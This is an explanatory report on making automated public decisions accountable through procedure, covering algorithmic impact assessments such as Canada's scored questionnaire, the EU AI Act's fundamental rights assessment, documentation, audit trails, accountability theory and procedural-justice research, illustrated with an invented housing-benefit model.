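# Making AI Decisions Understandable by Procedure: Impact Assessments, Documentation, Audit Trails and Redress

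## What does it mean to explain an AI decision by procedure?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or materially shapes. Governments and companies use such systems for welfare, housing, credit, hiring and immigration. Many of the systems rely on machine learning, in which a model derives its rules from past data. Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know about the output, meaning which facts about them led to a score or refusal. They may instead want to know about the process, including who built the system, what data they used, how it was tested and who is responsible for it. Explaining a decision by procedure means describing this process through assessments, documents, logs, audits and appeals. An organisation can do this without explaining the model's internal workings.

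An invented example shows the difference. A city receives 40,000 housing benefit claims a year. A model scores each claim and flags 2,000 for an officer, who may stop payment. The model therefore influences the decision, but the officer makes it. Group A makes 30,000 of the claims. The model flags 1,200 of them, of which 480 prove ineligible. Group B makes the other 10,000. The model flags 800 of them, of which 120 prove ineligible. The officer stops 1,000 payments, 400 of them wrongly.

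If the officer mistakenly stopped payment to a claimant in group B, an explanation of the output might be that the rent on the claim did not match the landlord's figure and that the household had moved twice in a year. This could help the claimant, who may be able to show that the landlord's figure is out of date. But the claimant cannot learn from it that the model flags 8 per cent of group B's claims and 4 per cent of group A's, or that only 15 per cent of the flags in group B are correct, against 40 per cent in group A. These rates describe 40,000 claims, so an explanation of a single claim does not contain them, however faithful it is to the model.

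Selbst and Barocas (2018) made a more general form of this argument in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, mainly with private lenders in mind. Many tools for explaining an output vary one input while holding the others constant and record how the result changes. Selbst and Barocas point out that this gives a usable list of reasons when a few inputs largely determine the result, but is much less useful when a great many inputs each contribute a little. People also tend to take the reasons for one decision as a general rule, while a complex model may treat the next, similar-looking case quite differently. Even a complete description of the model would not explain why it decides that way or whether it should. They argue that answering those questions requires looking at how people developed the model.

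The problem may lie outside the model. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, observe that problems often begin with the purpose for which an organisation uses a model, mistaken assumptions in its design, or the people around it. In the city, for example, the officer had the last chance to prevent all 400 wrongful stops.

Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes between explaining an AI system's output and explaining the process behind it. The ICO wrote the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and finalised it in May 2020, according to LexBlog. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* describes it as good-practice advice, not a statutory code. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* defines an outcome-based explanation as one that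 clarifies the result of a specific decision in everyday language, and a process-based explanation as one that demonstrates good governance across the system's design and use.

The ICO then lists six kinds of explanation (rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact) and applies the distinction to each. For data, the city would give an outcome-based explanation by telling the claimant what information about them the model used, and a process-based one by saying where the training data came from and how the city checked its quality. For fairness, the outcome-based explanation would cover whether similar claimants received the same decision, and the process-based one would cover how the city tested for bias. Strictly speaking, the responsibility explanation is all process, though the ICO adds that people need to know how to ask for a human review.

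Sources draw the boundary in different places. PyKale's *Process transparency*, teaching material from an open-source machine-learning project, separates process information from "system logic". It counts the data that a system used about a particular person as process information, whereas the ICO treats them as part of the outcome. The label matters little. To spot a mistake, a claimant needs the input data most, and the city can supply them only if it kept them.

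### The records over a system's life

Suppose the city buys its model from a company. The company is the developer, and the city, which uses the model on people, is the deployer. Before using the model, the city carries out an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured assessment of whom the system may harm and how. The city would check whether the model might flag groups A and B unevenly, and what happens to a household while its payment is on hold. The officials who approve the purchase read the assessment, and a regulator may too. European and British data protection law already requires something similar. According to the ICO's *Documentation*, an organisation must always complete a data protection impact assessment when it systematically and extensively profiles people for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

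At release, the developer hands over documents, mainly for the deployer, who has to judge whether a model that did well in the developer's tests suits this city's claimants. A datasheet records how a dataset was made, what it contains and what it should be used for. A model card summarises the model's intended uses, test results and limits. For a whole AI product, some developers publish a longer system card with its tests and safeguards. The ICO suggests recording, among other things, why the data was originally collected and, where relevant, error rates for separate groups. It acknowledges that a buyer may have to get some of this information from the vendor. That information is not always available. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the software belonged to a third party and was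 protected intellectual property.

Once the model is running, the city logs the input data, the model's score and version, the officer's name and what the officer did. These logs form an audit trail, the stored record from which someone can later reconstruct a particular decision. The version matters because a claim that the model flagged in March might have passed in June after an update. When a claimant complains, the city's own staff read the logs first. The developer may need them to trace a fault, and a tribunal may want the entry for a single claim.

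In an audit, someone other than the team that built the system examines it or its records against stated criteria. The auditor is the only reader with reason to go through everything, and the most likely to count flags by group and find the 8 and 4 per cent figures. The auditor's report goes to the city and the developer, and often to a regulator.

Finally, the claimant should receive a notice that says a model played a part, gives the reasons for the decision and says whom to contact. An appeal may then restore the payment. These are forms of redress, which are ways for a person to have a decision explained, reviewed or corrected, or to receive compensation. The city might also list the model in a public register of the automated systems it uses, though few claimants with overdue rent will consult it.

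Most of these procedures come from outside AI. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required United States federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before major projects, and privacy regulators later adapted this approach to databases. The data protection impact assessment descends from the regulators' work, and the algorithmic impact assessment borrows from both the environmental and privacy traditions, though how much either has changed decisions is disputed. Datasheets come from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. Computer scientists proposed in 2018 that every dataset should have one. Cobbe and colleagues took the idea of keeping records throughout the process from English administrative law, in which a court reviewing an official's decision examines how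 the official reached it, starting well before the decision itself.

More documentation does not always help. Cobbe and colleagues describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people running a system never think to record organisational facts that a reviewer will later need. They also warn of the opposite failure, in which an organisation provides so much information, or provides it in such a form, that the reader cannot use it. Each record therefore has to suit a particular reader.

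### Accountability and procedural fairness

In the sequence above, the claimant reads only one letter and depends on others to read the rest, so it matters whether those readers can act on what they find. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions. He proposed defining it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what they did. The forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, a lost post or bad publicity.

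Transparency alone does not make the city accountable. It can put its model card online, but unless a particular body can question it about the card, nobody has held it to account. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires sanctions. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, because otherwise the actor is only offering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" so as not to exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anybody but still get wrongs put right.

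Accountability in this sense is retrospective, so an impact assessment done before launch does not provide it on its own. Bovens would class the city's consultation with tenants' groups before launch as participation. It becomes part of an accountability arrangement if a council committee can ask, a year later, why the city went ahead with a model whose assessment had predicted the gap between the two groups. Officials may act differently beforehand because they expect that question, and Bovens counts such anticipation among the purposes of accountability.

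*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the scheme to AI and adds a last step, in which the judgement leads to changes in the system. Kun finds that work on AI accountability concentrates on getting information out and often leaves out the discussion that should follow. He sometimes treats the AI itself as the agent that gives the account. That seems implausible for the city's model, because only the developer and the deployer can owe anyone a justification or pay a penalty.

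Research on procedural justice examines procedural fairness from the point of view of the people who receive decisions. Procedural fairness is the fairness of how a decision is reached, as distinct from the fairness of its outcome. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews three decades of this research. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and ways of settling them, described without words such as "judge" or "lawyer". A strong majority thought it fairest for advocates to present each side's case to a third party, who then decides. Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, a say in what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, from decision control, a say in the result. People will give up decision control if they keep some process control.

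Thibaut and Walker supposed that people want a hearing because it improves their chances. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind later argued that people also value a hearing because neutral, courteous treatment signals that an authority regards them as full members of the group. The effect appears outside the laboratory. In a study cited by MacCoun, litigants in United States federal courts could accept or reject an arbitrator's award. Acceptance was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (0.47 on a standardised scale) than with the size of the award (0.20). In a Californian survey by Tyler and Yuen Huo, fair treatment predicted whether people accepted the outcome of an encounter with the police or courts (0.32) far better than the fairness of the outcome did (0.09). For actual compliance, both figures were below 0.1. Surveys of this kind cannot establish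 causation, though experiments with simulated disputes have produced similar results.

The most relevant finding for benefit claimants is that procedure affects people's reactions most when the outcome is unfavourable. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report this in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, a review of 45 independent samples. Reactions are worst when an unfavourable outcome follows an unfair procedure. In one of the experiments, underpaid participants stole most when the experimenter had also treated them unfairly. The review tabulates studies that found a significant interaction between procedure and outcome but does not pool them statistically, so it is better evidence for the form of the effect than for its size.

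Proper procedure may not make a wrong decision seem fair, which bears directly on the 400 wrongful stops. MacCoun reports a study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and a colleague in which people given independent evidence of a defendant's innocence judged a conviction unfair, however proper the trial had been. Claimants who know they are eligible may be just as unwilling to accept a wrongful stop. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the older findings apply to decisions shaped by AI.

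### Deserving trust and receiving it

Nearly all of this research measures what people think of a procedure. MacCoun concludes that an authority could exploit the effect by giving people a respectful hearing in place of a good decision. We therefore need to separate whether a system deserves reliance (trustworthiness) from whether people think it does (perceived trustworthiness). *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 conference papers, notes that the AI literature uses "trustworthiness" for both.

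In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a March 2009 lecture to auditors, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that an audit is worth having because it can support and reveal trustworthiness, and so give people a reason to trust or to withhold trust. Any system of accountability can therefore be judged by whether it improves conduct and whether it helps outsiders place their trust well, and some systems do neither.

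| | Claimants' confidence rises | Claimants' confidence does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **The system improves** | An audit finds the gap between groups; the city corrects the model and explains the change in terms claimants can follow | Staff find a faulty data feed in the logs and repair it; wrongful stops fall, and nobody outside hears of it |
| **The system does not improve** | The city adds a certification badge and a more courteous letter; the officer still stops 400 payments wrongly | The city files an impact assessment that nobody reads |

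Either kind of trustworthiness can increase without the other because they depend on different readers. The system improves when someone with power over it, such as the developer, the city or a regulator, learns something from a record and acts on it. Most claimants never see that record, so they judge by cues. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model of this process, adapted from the psychology of how people judge one another's character. In this model, an accurate judgement requires a relevant, available cue that the person notices and uses properly. One party's assessment, such as a certifier's label, also becomes the next party's cue.

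The courteous letter is an example of what *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) calls a prominent irrelevant cue, which shapes trust without reflecting anything about the model. The silent repair is the opposite case, good work that outsiders cannot see. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) attributes a general shortfall in public trust to this lack of visibility and proposes independent certification as the cure, based on its use in industries such as finance and food safety. O'Neill's example from medicine is less hopeful. Doctors who are very likely trustworthy must give patients consent forms that the patients cannot understand, and may end up less trusted than if they had given a simple and honest account.

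Procedures can also lower either quantity. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a decision record must preserve, cites research on organisations that had introduced record-keeping for accountability. Most respondents who noticed a change thought it was for the better, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, or falsified them. Confidence may also fall for a better reason. If the city published that 85 per cent of its flags in group B are mistaken, claimants would probably trust the model less, and the disclosure would have succeeded by O'Neill's standard.

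## How does an algorithmic impact assessment work?

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, April 2018), the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed that public agencies assess automated systems in five steps. The agency reviews the system before buying it, then discloses its plans and findings to the public. The public then has a period to comment. After that, people who think the agency has ignored a serious problem can challenge it formally. The agency must also renew the assessment periodically.

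In the invented city, officials would publish their assessment before they signed a contract, and a tenants' group could object that the training data came from years when inspectors concentrated on group B's neighbourhoods. If the city bought the model anyway, the group could pursue its objection further. This design relies mostly on outsiders to put pressure on the agency, and they can only respond to what it discloses. Reisman and colleagues therefore discuss how to define an "automated decision system" and what to do about trade secrecy. A narrow definition might exclude a model that only flags claims for an officer.

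Canada's federal government made a version of the idea compulsory a year later. This version kept the self-assessment, publication and renewal, and added a score. It left out the public comment period and any way to challenge the assessment itself.

### Canada's questionnaire and its score

Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since April 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). The requirement comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. (The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees how the federal government is run.) The directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client, so it applies even to tools that only sort cases for an officer,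 such as the immigration department's system for visa applications. It does not apply to systems in a test environment.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that a department completes the questionnaire twice. It does so at the start of design, when many answers still describe plans, and again before launch, to check the answers against the system it built. It then publishes the final results in English and French on the government's open data portal. It must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

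The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives their wording. Some questions are factual, such as who built the system and whether the algorithm is a trade secret. Others require the department to predict how long the effects of a decision could last, whether they could be reversed, and how badly the system could affect someone it wrongly includes or overlooks.

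In one group of questions, the department must say whether it has assessed the system's performance for clients who differ in characteristics such as age, race and disability. If it found differences, it must say whether they are justified and what it has done about them. To answer honestly, a city that had run this test would have to report that its flags are much less accurate for group B. But a department may also answer that it has not run the test, and explain why. The directive separately requires departments to develop processes for testing data and models for bias before launch.

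Each answer can add points. The risk questions produce a raw impact score of up to 169, and the mitigation questions produce a separate score of up to 77. If a department earns less than 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, they have no effect and the raw score stands. If it earns 80 per cent or more, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines one of four impact levels:

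| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| **Expected impact** | Little or none; brief | Moderate; short-term | High; hard to reverse | Very high; irreversible |
| **Peer review** | None | At least one expert | At least two experts | At least two experts |
| **Notice to clients** | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
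| **Explanation** | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal |
| **Final decision** | System may decide | System may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
| **Approval to operate** | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The score bands are current, but the requirements below them come from the directive as it stood in April 2024. The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat confirms that the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the impact level. In the 2024 text, a department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Some duties apply at every level, including consulting lawyers, monitoring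 outcomes and telling clients how to challenge a decision.

No score forbids a system. A project at Level IV can still go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it.

### Scoring the city's model

The directive does not bind cities, but suppose the invented city used it. The Secretariat's page on the tool gives the maximum score for each area but not the points for each answer, so the city's scores below are invented but stay within the real maximums.

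| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | City's score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 | Serves disadvantaged groups; attracts public scrutiny |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 | An outside company built and configured it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 | Trade secret; hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 | Housing benefits fall into one of eight listed categories |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 | A stopped payment can cost a household its home |
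| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 | Personal data from several sources |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **88** | |

The total of 88 is 52 per cent of the maximum, which puts the model at Level III. Under the 2024 requirements, the city would need approval from its most senior official, two expert reviewers and a published description of the system. A human would have to make the final decision, as the officer already does.

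Now suppose a more optimistic official fills in the form. They might rate a wrongly stopped payment "likely reversible" because an appeal can restore the money, instead of "difficult to reverse" because the household could be evicted. They might also expect its effects to last for months instead of years, and rate both the effect on health and well-being and the effect of wrongly including someone as moderate instead of high. If each of these four changes removes one point, the total falls to 84, just under 50 per cent, and the model drops to Level II. Although neither the model nor the officer has become more accurate, the city now needs only one reviewer and no senior approval, and the directive would let it remove the officer.

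The discount for mitigation can have the same effect. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the city needs 62 mitigation points. With 61, its score stays at 88, but one more point lowers it to 74.8, or 44 per cent, and returns the model to Level II. Any raw score from 87 to 99 drops a level in this way. The deciding point could come from just keeping a log of each time officers overrode the model, which was worth one point in an earlier version of the tool.

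A department can qualify for the discount without consulting the people affected, because consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department can also benefit from not knowing the answer to a question, because the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. A city that had never investigated a risk could therefore score lower than one that had investigated and found it.

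The total score is also a poor guide to how badly a system could harm someone, because a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. A project that scored all 52 points for impact and none for anything else would reach only 31 per cent, which is Level II, described in the directive as moderate impact. No real project would score like this, because a system that can seriously harm people will nearly always raise some concerns about data or design.

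The result also depends on the version of the tool, as two assessments of similar models show. Employment and Social Development Canada, which is responsible for unemployment insurance, had a backlog of claims awaiting recalculation. It used machine learning to predict whether recalculating each claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that staff could close the claims where the benefit would not change. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the earlier model show 27 points and Level II. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the later model, completed with a newer version of the tool, show 30 points and Level I. The score rose while the level fell, so the difference in level must come from the revised scoring. The department did not have to obtain a peer review or notify claimants for the later model.

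Questions about data produced 18 of the later model's 30 points. Drawing on several data sources added four, and connecting to other IT systems added four. The answers on reversibility, duration, rights, equality, health and economic interests added only six points in total, because the department chose the lowest rating for each.

Some of those ratings are debatable. The department reported that the model identified unchanged claims with 90 per cent accuracy. In the earlier assessment, it estimated that claimants who should have received more would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. It rated the effect on economic interests as "little to no impact" in both assessments. Someone who had relied on unemployment benefit might disagree, but the department consulted no external groups about either model. In the later assessment, it explained why the effects on rights would be small by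 repeating a paragraph about reducing officers' workload from elsewhere on the form.

Despite these weaknesses, the score is useful because it gives a department a definite list of duties. Publishing the assessment also lets outsiders see which answers led to those duties, as the unemployment insurance assessments show. But the department that wants the system also chooses the answers, and when the score is close to a threshold, a few answers determine how much scrutiny it faces.

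### The EU's assessment of fundamental rights

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines "high-risk" systems mainly by listing uses, rather than by a score. Article 27 requires certain deployers of these systems to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do so for nearly all the standalone uses on the list. So must any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The list includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits, so a city in the EU would have to complete the assessment before it first used the model. The company that built the model would not have to, although the Act gives developers other duties.

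Article 27 requires the deployer to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the information that the developer supplied
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its arrangements for complaints

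For the city, the third and fourth items matter most. The city would have to name group B and describe the risk that the model will wrongly flag that group's claims more often than others'. It can do this only if the developer or the city itself has tested the model separately for each group. The last item would cover how quickly the city restores a payment that the officer should not have stopped.

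The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, using a template that the Commission's AI Office must prepare. The deployer can start without waiting for the authority to approve the assessment. Deployers that are public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. The deployer must update the assessment if the facts change, but it may rely on an earlier one in similar cases. This saves work when ten cities buy the same model, though the earlier assessment could be unsuitable for a city with a different population.

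A Canadian department can reduce its duties by choosing milder answers. Under Article 27, an EU deployer's duty depends on who it is and what it uses the system for, so milder answers would not reduce it. But Article 27 does not say how to judge the seriousness of a risk, so the city could write a few bland sentences under every heading and still appear to have completed the assessment.

The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which predates the Act, requires a team to discuss and answer its questions together (Government of the Netherlands, 2022). The questions cover three stages of the decision to use an algorithm, followed by a final part on fundamental rights. Discussion may bring out disagreements that a multiple-choice form would hide, but it makes assessments hard to compare.

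### Rating each right separately

In 2026, the European Commission published a more structured method for researchers. The assessor rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels and does not average the ratings across rights.

One right at stake in the city's case is the right to non-discrimination. In group B, 680 of the 10,000 claims (6.8 per cent) receive a mistaken flag, compared with 720 of 30,000 (2.4 per cent) in group A, so the rate is almost three times as high for group B. Whether this is unlawful discrimination depends partly on whether the city can justify it, but the unequal treatment is already happening, so an assessor could reasonably rate its likelihood at the highest of the four levels.

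Severity is harder to judge. A mistaken flag may mean only a short delay while the officer checks the claim. But if the officer stops the payment, the household may fall behind with the rent and lose its home, and paying the arrears months later will not bring the tenancy back. An assessor might choose the third level, reserving the fourth for harm that almost nobody could recover from, while a tenants' group might choose the fourth. The Canadian form requires much the same judgement, but here readers can see the disagreement beside the right it concerns.

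Suppose the assessor also considered four rights that the model barely affects, such as freedom of expression, and gave each the lowest severity rating. The average severity across the five rights would be 1.4 out of 4. This looks reassuring only because the list includes rights that were never at risk, and adding more of them would lower the average further. An average across claimants can mislead in a similar way. Mistaken flags affect 3.5 per cent of all the city's claims, about half the rate in group B.

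Separate ratings also have a drawback. Canada's single score automatically triggers a set of duties, but when a city rates a risk four for likelihood and three for severity, someone still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. A city that wants to keep its model may decide that the risk is acceptable.

The Catalan data protection authority's tool, published in 2025, also treats each right separately but splits both ratings into two parts. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure (how many of the people concerned it could reach). Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it. For the city, this would separate how bad an eviction is from how hard it is for a household to get a wrongly stopped payment restored. A faster appeal would make the payment easier to restore without changing the gravity rating. The assessor repeats the rating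 after choosing safeguards, so a reader can see how much the city expects each safeguard to achieve.

### Data protection assessments and the law in December 2026

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force and will start later than the EU first planned. The European Parliament adopted its position on the amending regulation on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the regulation on 29 June (Lynx Legal, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The rules for standalone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 27 concerns the standalone uses,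 so a city in the EU does not have to complete a fundamental rights assessment until December 2027.

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires an organisation to complete a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The organisation must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out its safeguards. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people concerned. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, it must consult the data protection regulator before it starts processing. The GDPR does not require it to publish the assessment.

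The two assessments overlap a good deal, because the GDPR protects rights and freedoms in general, not only privacy. The AI Act therefore lets a deployer use its data protection assessment for any part of Article 27 that the assessment already covers, and add what is missing. The city would probably need to add its arrangements for human oversight and a fuller account of how the model affects each group. One risk is that officials will copy the older document and add very little.

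In the United States, California has the most developed duty of this kind for private companies. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, made under the state's consumer privacy law, took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses, so a large company that screens tenants for landlords might have to comply, but a Californian city would not. A business they cover must complete a risk assessment before it uses automated technology to make a significant decision about someone's housing, credit, education, employment or healthcare. It must also complete one before selling personal information or processing sensitive information. Colorado has replaced an AI law that contained a similar duty.

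The business must weigh the benefits of the processing against the risks to consumers' privacy, taking its safeguards into account. It has until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that began before the regulations took effect and is still going on. By 1 April 2028 it must send the agency summary information about the assessments it completed in 2026 and 2027, with a declaration from an executive. The agency and the state's attorney general can demand the full assessments, but the business does not have to show them to the tenants it screens.

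## Do impact assessments change the systems they assess?

Governments require impact assessments hoping that departments and companies will find problems early enough to fix them. To show that this happens, a researcher would need a project that someone changed, delayed or dropped because of its assessment, and some idea of what would have happened without the assessment. Suppose the invented city reports in its assessment that the model flags group B's claims twice as often as group A's, and then retrains the model. The assessment may have caused the change, or the city's data team may have already noticed the gap in ordinary testing and written it down because the form had a space for it.

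Researchers could try to separate the two by comparing similar projects with and without an assessment, or departments that came under the rule at different times, but no published study appears to have done so. Canada's published assessments are a poor substitute because departments publish the final results just before launch. A project that officials abandoned after the first round of questions may leave no public trace, so the record could omit the cases in which an assessment had the most effect.

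### What happens when people fill in the forms

The nearest thing to an experiment is a classroom study by Johnson and Heidari (2023), *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*. They asked 38 students on a course about AI and society to complete one of three real impact assessment templates: Canada's, Microsoft's or one from the CIO Council, a body of United States federal technology officials. The students worked in teams, playing the roles of machine learning scientist, product manager and representative of the users. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot for interviewing job applicants, and the other half assessed a general-purpose one. The students had a single 80-minute class, with a questionnaire before and after the exercise.

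After the assessment, half the students changed which value, such as fairness or safety, they considered most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and more of them suggested remedies instead of only naming harms. But every team completed an assessment, so we cannot tell how many students would have changed their minds after just discussing the chatbot for an hour.

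The differences between the templates are more informative. Five students who had used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and nobody else did. Several who had used the CIO Council's template worried about children. Each template had a question about the concern its users raised. The numbers are tiny, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, but it seems people tend to find the risks covered by a form's questions. A city whose form had no question about separate groups might easily miss the gap between A and B.

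*AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) reports a trial with ten companies, which, unlike students, had products to protect. The trial ran in Europe from September to November 2020 under Open Loop, a programme that Facebook started and supported. Each company picked one of its own AI applications and simulated an assessment of it, at first with only the text of a draft law. Later the companies received a playbook with step-by-step instructions, a catalogue of harms and examples of remedies. After reading it, all of them said that they would change their risk assessment. That does not mean they would change their products, and they had little reason to do so in a simulation.

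The trial is more useful for showing where assessments go wrong. Most of the companies considered only risks in how their system was built and how well it performed, such as biased data. They overlooked effects on people's well-being or autonomy, and people's tendency to rely on the system too much. They also fell short on two of the draft law's four steps, judging how serious each risk was and how much of it would remain after the safeguards. Andrade and Kontschieder recommend that lawmakers rely on a procedure of this kind instead of fixed rules for particular sectors. Facebook had an obvious interest in that recommendation, and ten companies are too few to show that it is right.

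Other companies have trouble with the last of those steps too. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit with corporate members, consulted more than 60 companies for *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024). Many found it hard to tell whether their safeguards had reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Some risks are a matter of judgement, and others have no standard measure. A system may also behave differently in use than in tests. Berrick gives the example of a chatbot that produces far fewer stereotypes in tests after its developer adds safeguards, but the improvement may not hold once the public uses it.

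The invented city could report that its safeguard had worked or that it had failed, depending on which measure it chose. If it retrained the model to flag 4 per cent of group B's claims, the same share as in group A, the gap in flag rates would disappear. But if only 15 per cent of group B's flags were correct, as before, 340 of the group's 10,000 claims would still be flagged by mistake. That is 3.4 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in group A. A flag would also still be much less likely to be correct in group B than in group A.

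Berrick also reports that risk managers who call a use of AI very risky may meet resistance, because companies feel pressure to adopt the technology. Their leaders may tell them to focus on managing the risk instead. If this is common, assessments will more often add safeguards to projects than stop them. The companies spoke anonymously, which probably made them more candid, but Berrick reports what "many" or "some" of them experienced without giving rates.

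### How many Canadian systems have a published assessment?

An assessment cannot change a system if nobody carries it out. Canadian departments have to publish theirs, so compliance should be easy to check. In April 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario released a register of 303 automated tools, 95 per cent of them used by federal agencies. Redden had spent two years compiling it from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. The government's own list of impact assessments had 18 entries, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The researchers behind the register pointed out in The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* that the directive was supposed to make government AI more transparent.

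The true rate of compliance is almost certainly higher than the 6 per cent obtained by dividing 18 by 303, because many of the 303 systems did not need an assessment. The Treasury Board told reporters that the directive concerns uses of AI that directly affect people or businesses, and that many federal uses do not. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency, for example, uses machine learning to track invasive plants and insects. Redden's register also includes pilot projects that had already ended. These figures are not enough to calculate the true rate.

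Later counts also don't show what share of the systems covered by the directive have been assessed. The World Privacy Forum found that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. In November 2025 the federal government launched a register of more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register combines early experiments with tools in daily use, so its total is not the right denominator. An auditor would have to check whether the directive applied to each system and, if so, whether it had a current assessment. No such audit has come to light. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, says only that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal, "and some are".

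People can disagree about whether the directive applies to a tool. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute over Chinook, which Canada's immigration department has used since 2018 to condense visa files into simplified views. Immigration lawyers complain that officers rely on the condensed files and refuse applicants in stock phrases. The department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. But the directive's coverage does not depend on whether a tool counts as AI, so the disagreement is really about how far a summary shapes the officer's decision.

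The published assessments also vary in quality. Benoit Deshaies, an official who helps oversee them, told the World Privacy Forum that they had improved since 2019. IT staff often wrote the early ones without much help from lawyers or people who knew about social effects. The Treasury Board's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges and risks. The Government of Canada has since given departments more space on the form to explain impacts and safeguards, and in January 2025 it issued a guide to peer review. These steps should produce fuller documents, but they are not evidence that the systems have changed.

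### Canada's visa triage system

Das and colleagues mainly studied a different tool from the same department. It sorts overseas applications for temporary resident visas by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer must still decide whether those applicants are admissible to Canada, and only officers can refuse an application. Das and colleagues compared what applicants wrote on Reddit with the department's published impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research body.

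The official documents are reassuring. The department's answers put the system at Level II, or moderate impact, and it rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions required a long written explanation. The department reported bias tests, audit trails and a log of when officers overrode the system, but noted that many of these materials were not public. The reviewers called the department's approach "excellent, simple and clear" and praised its choice of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple tests.

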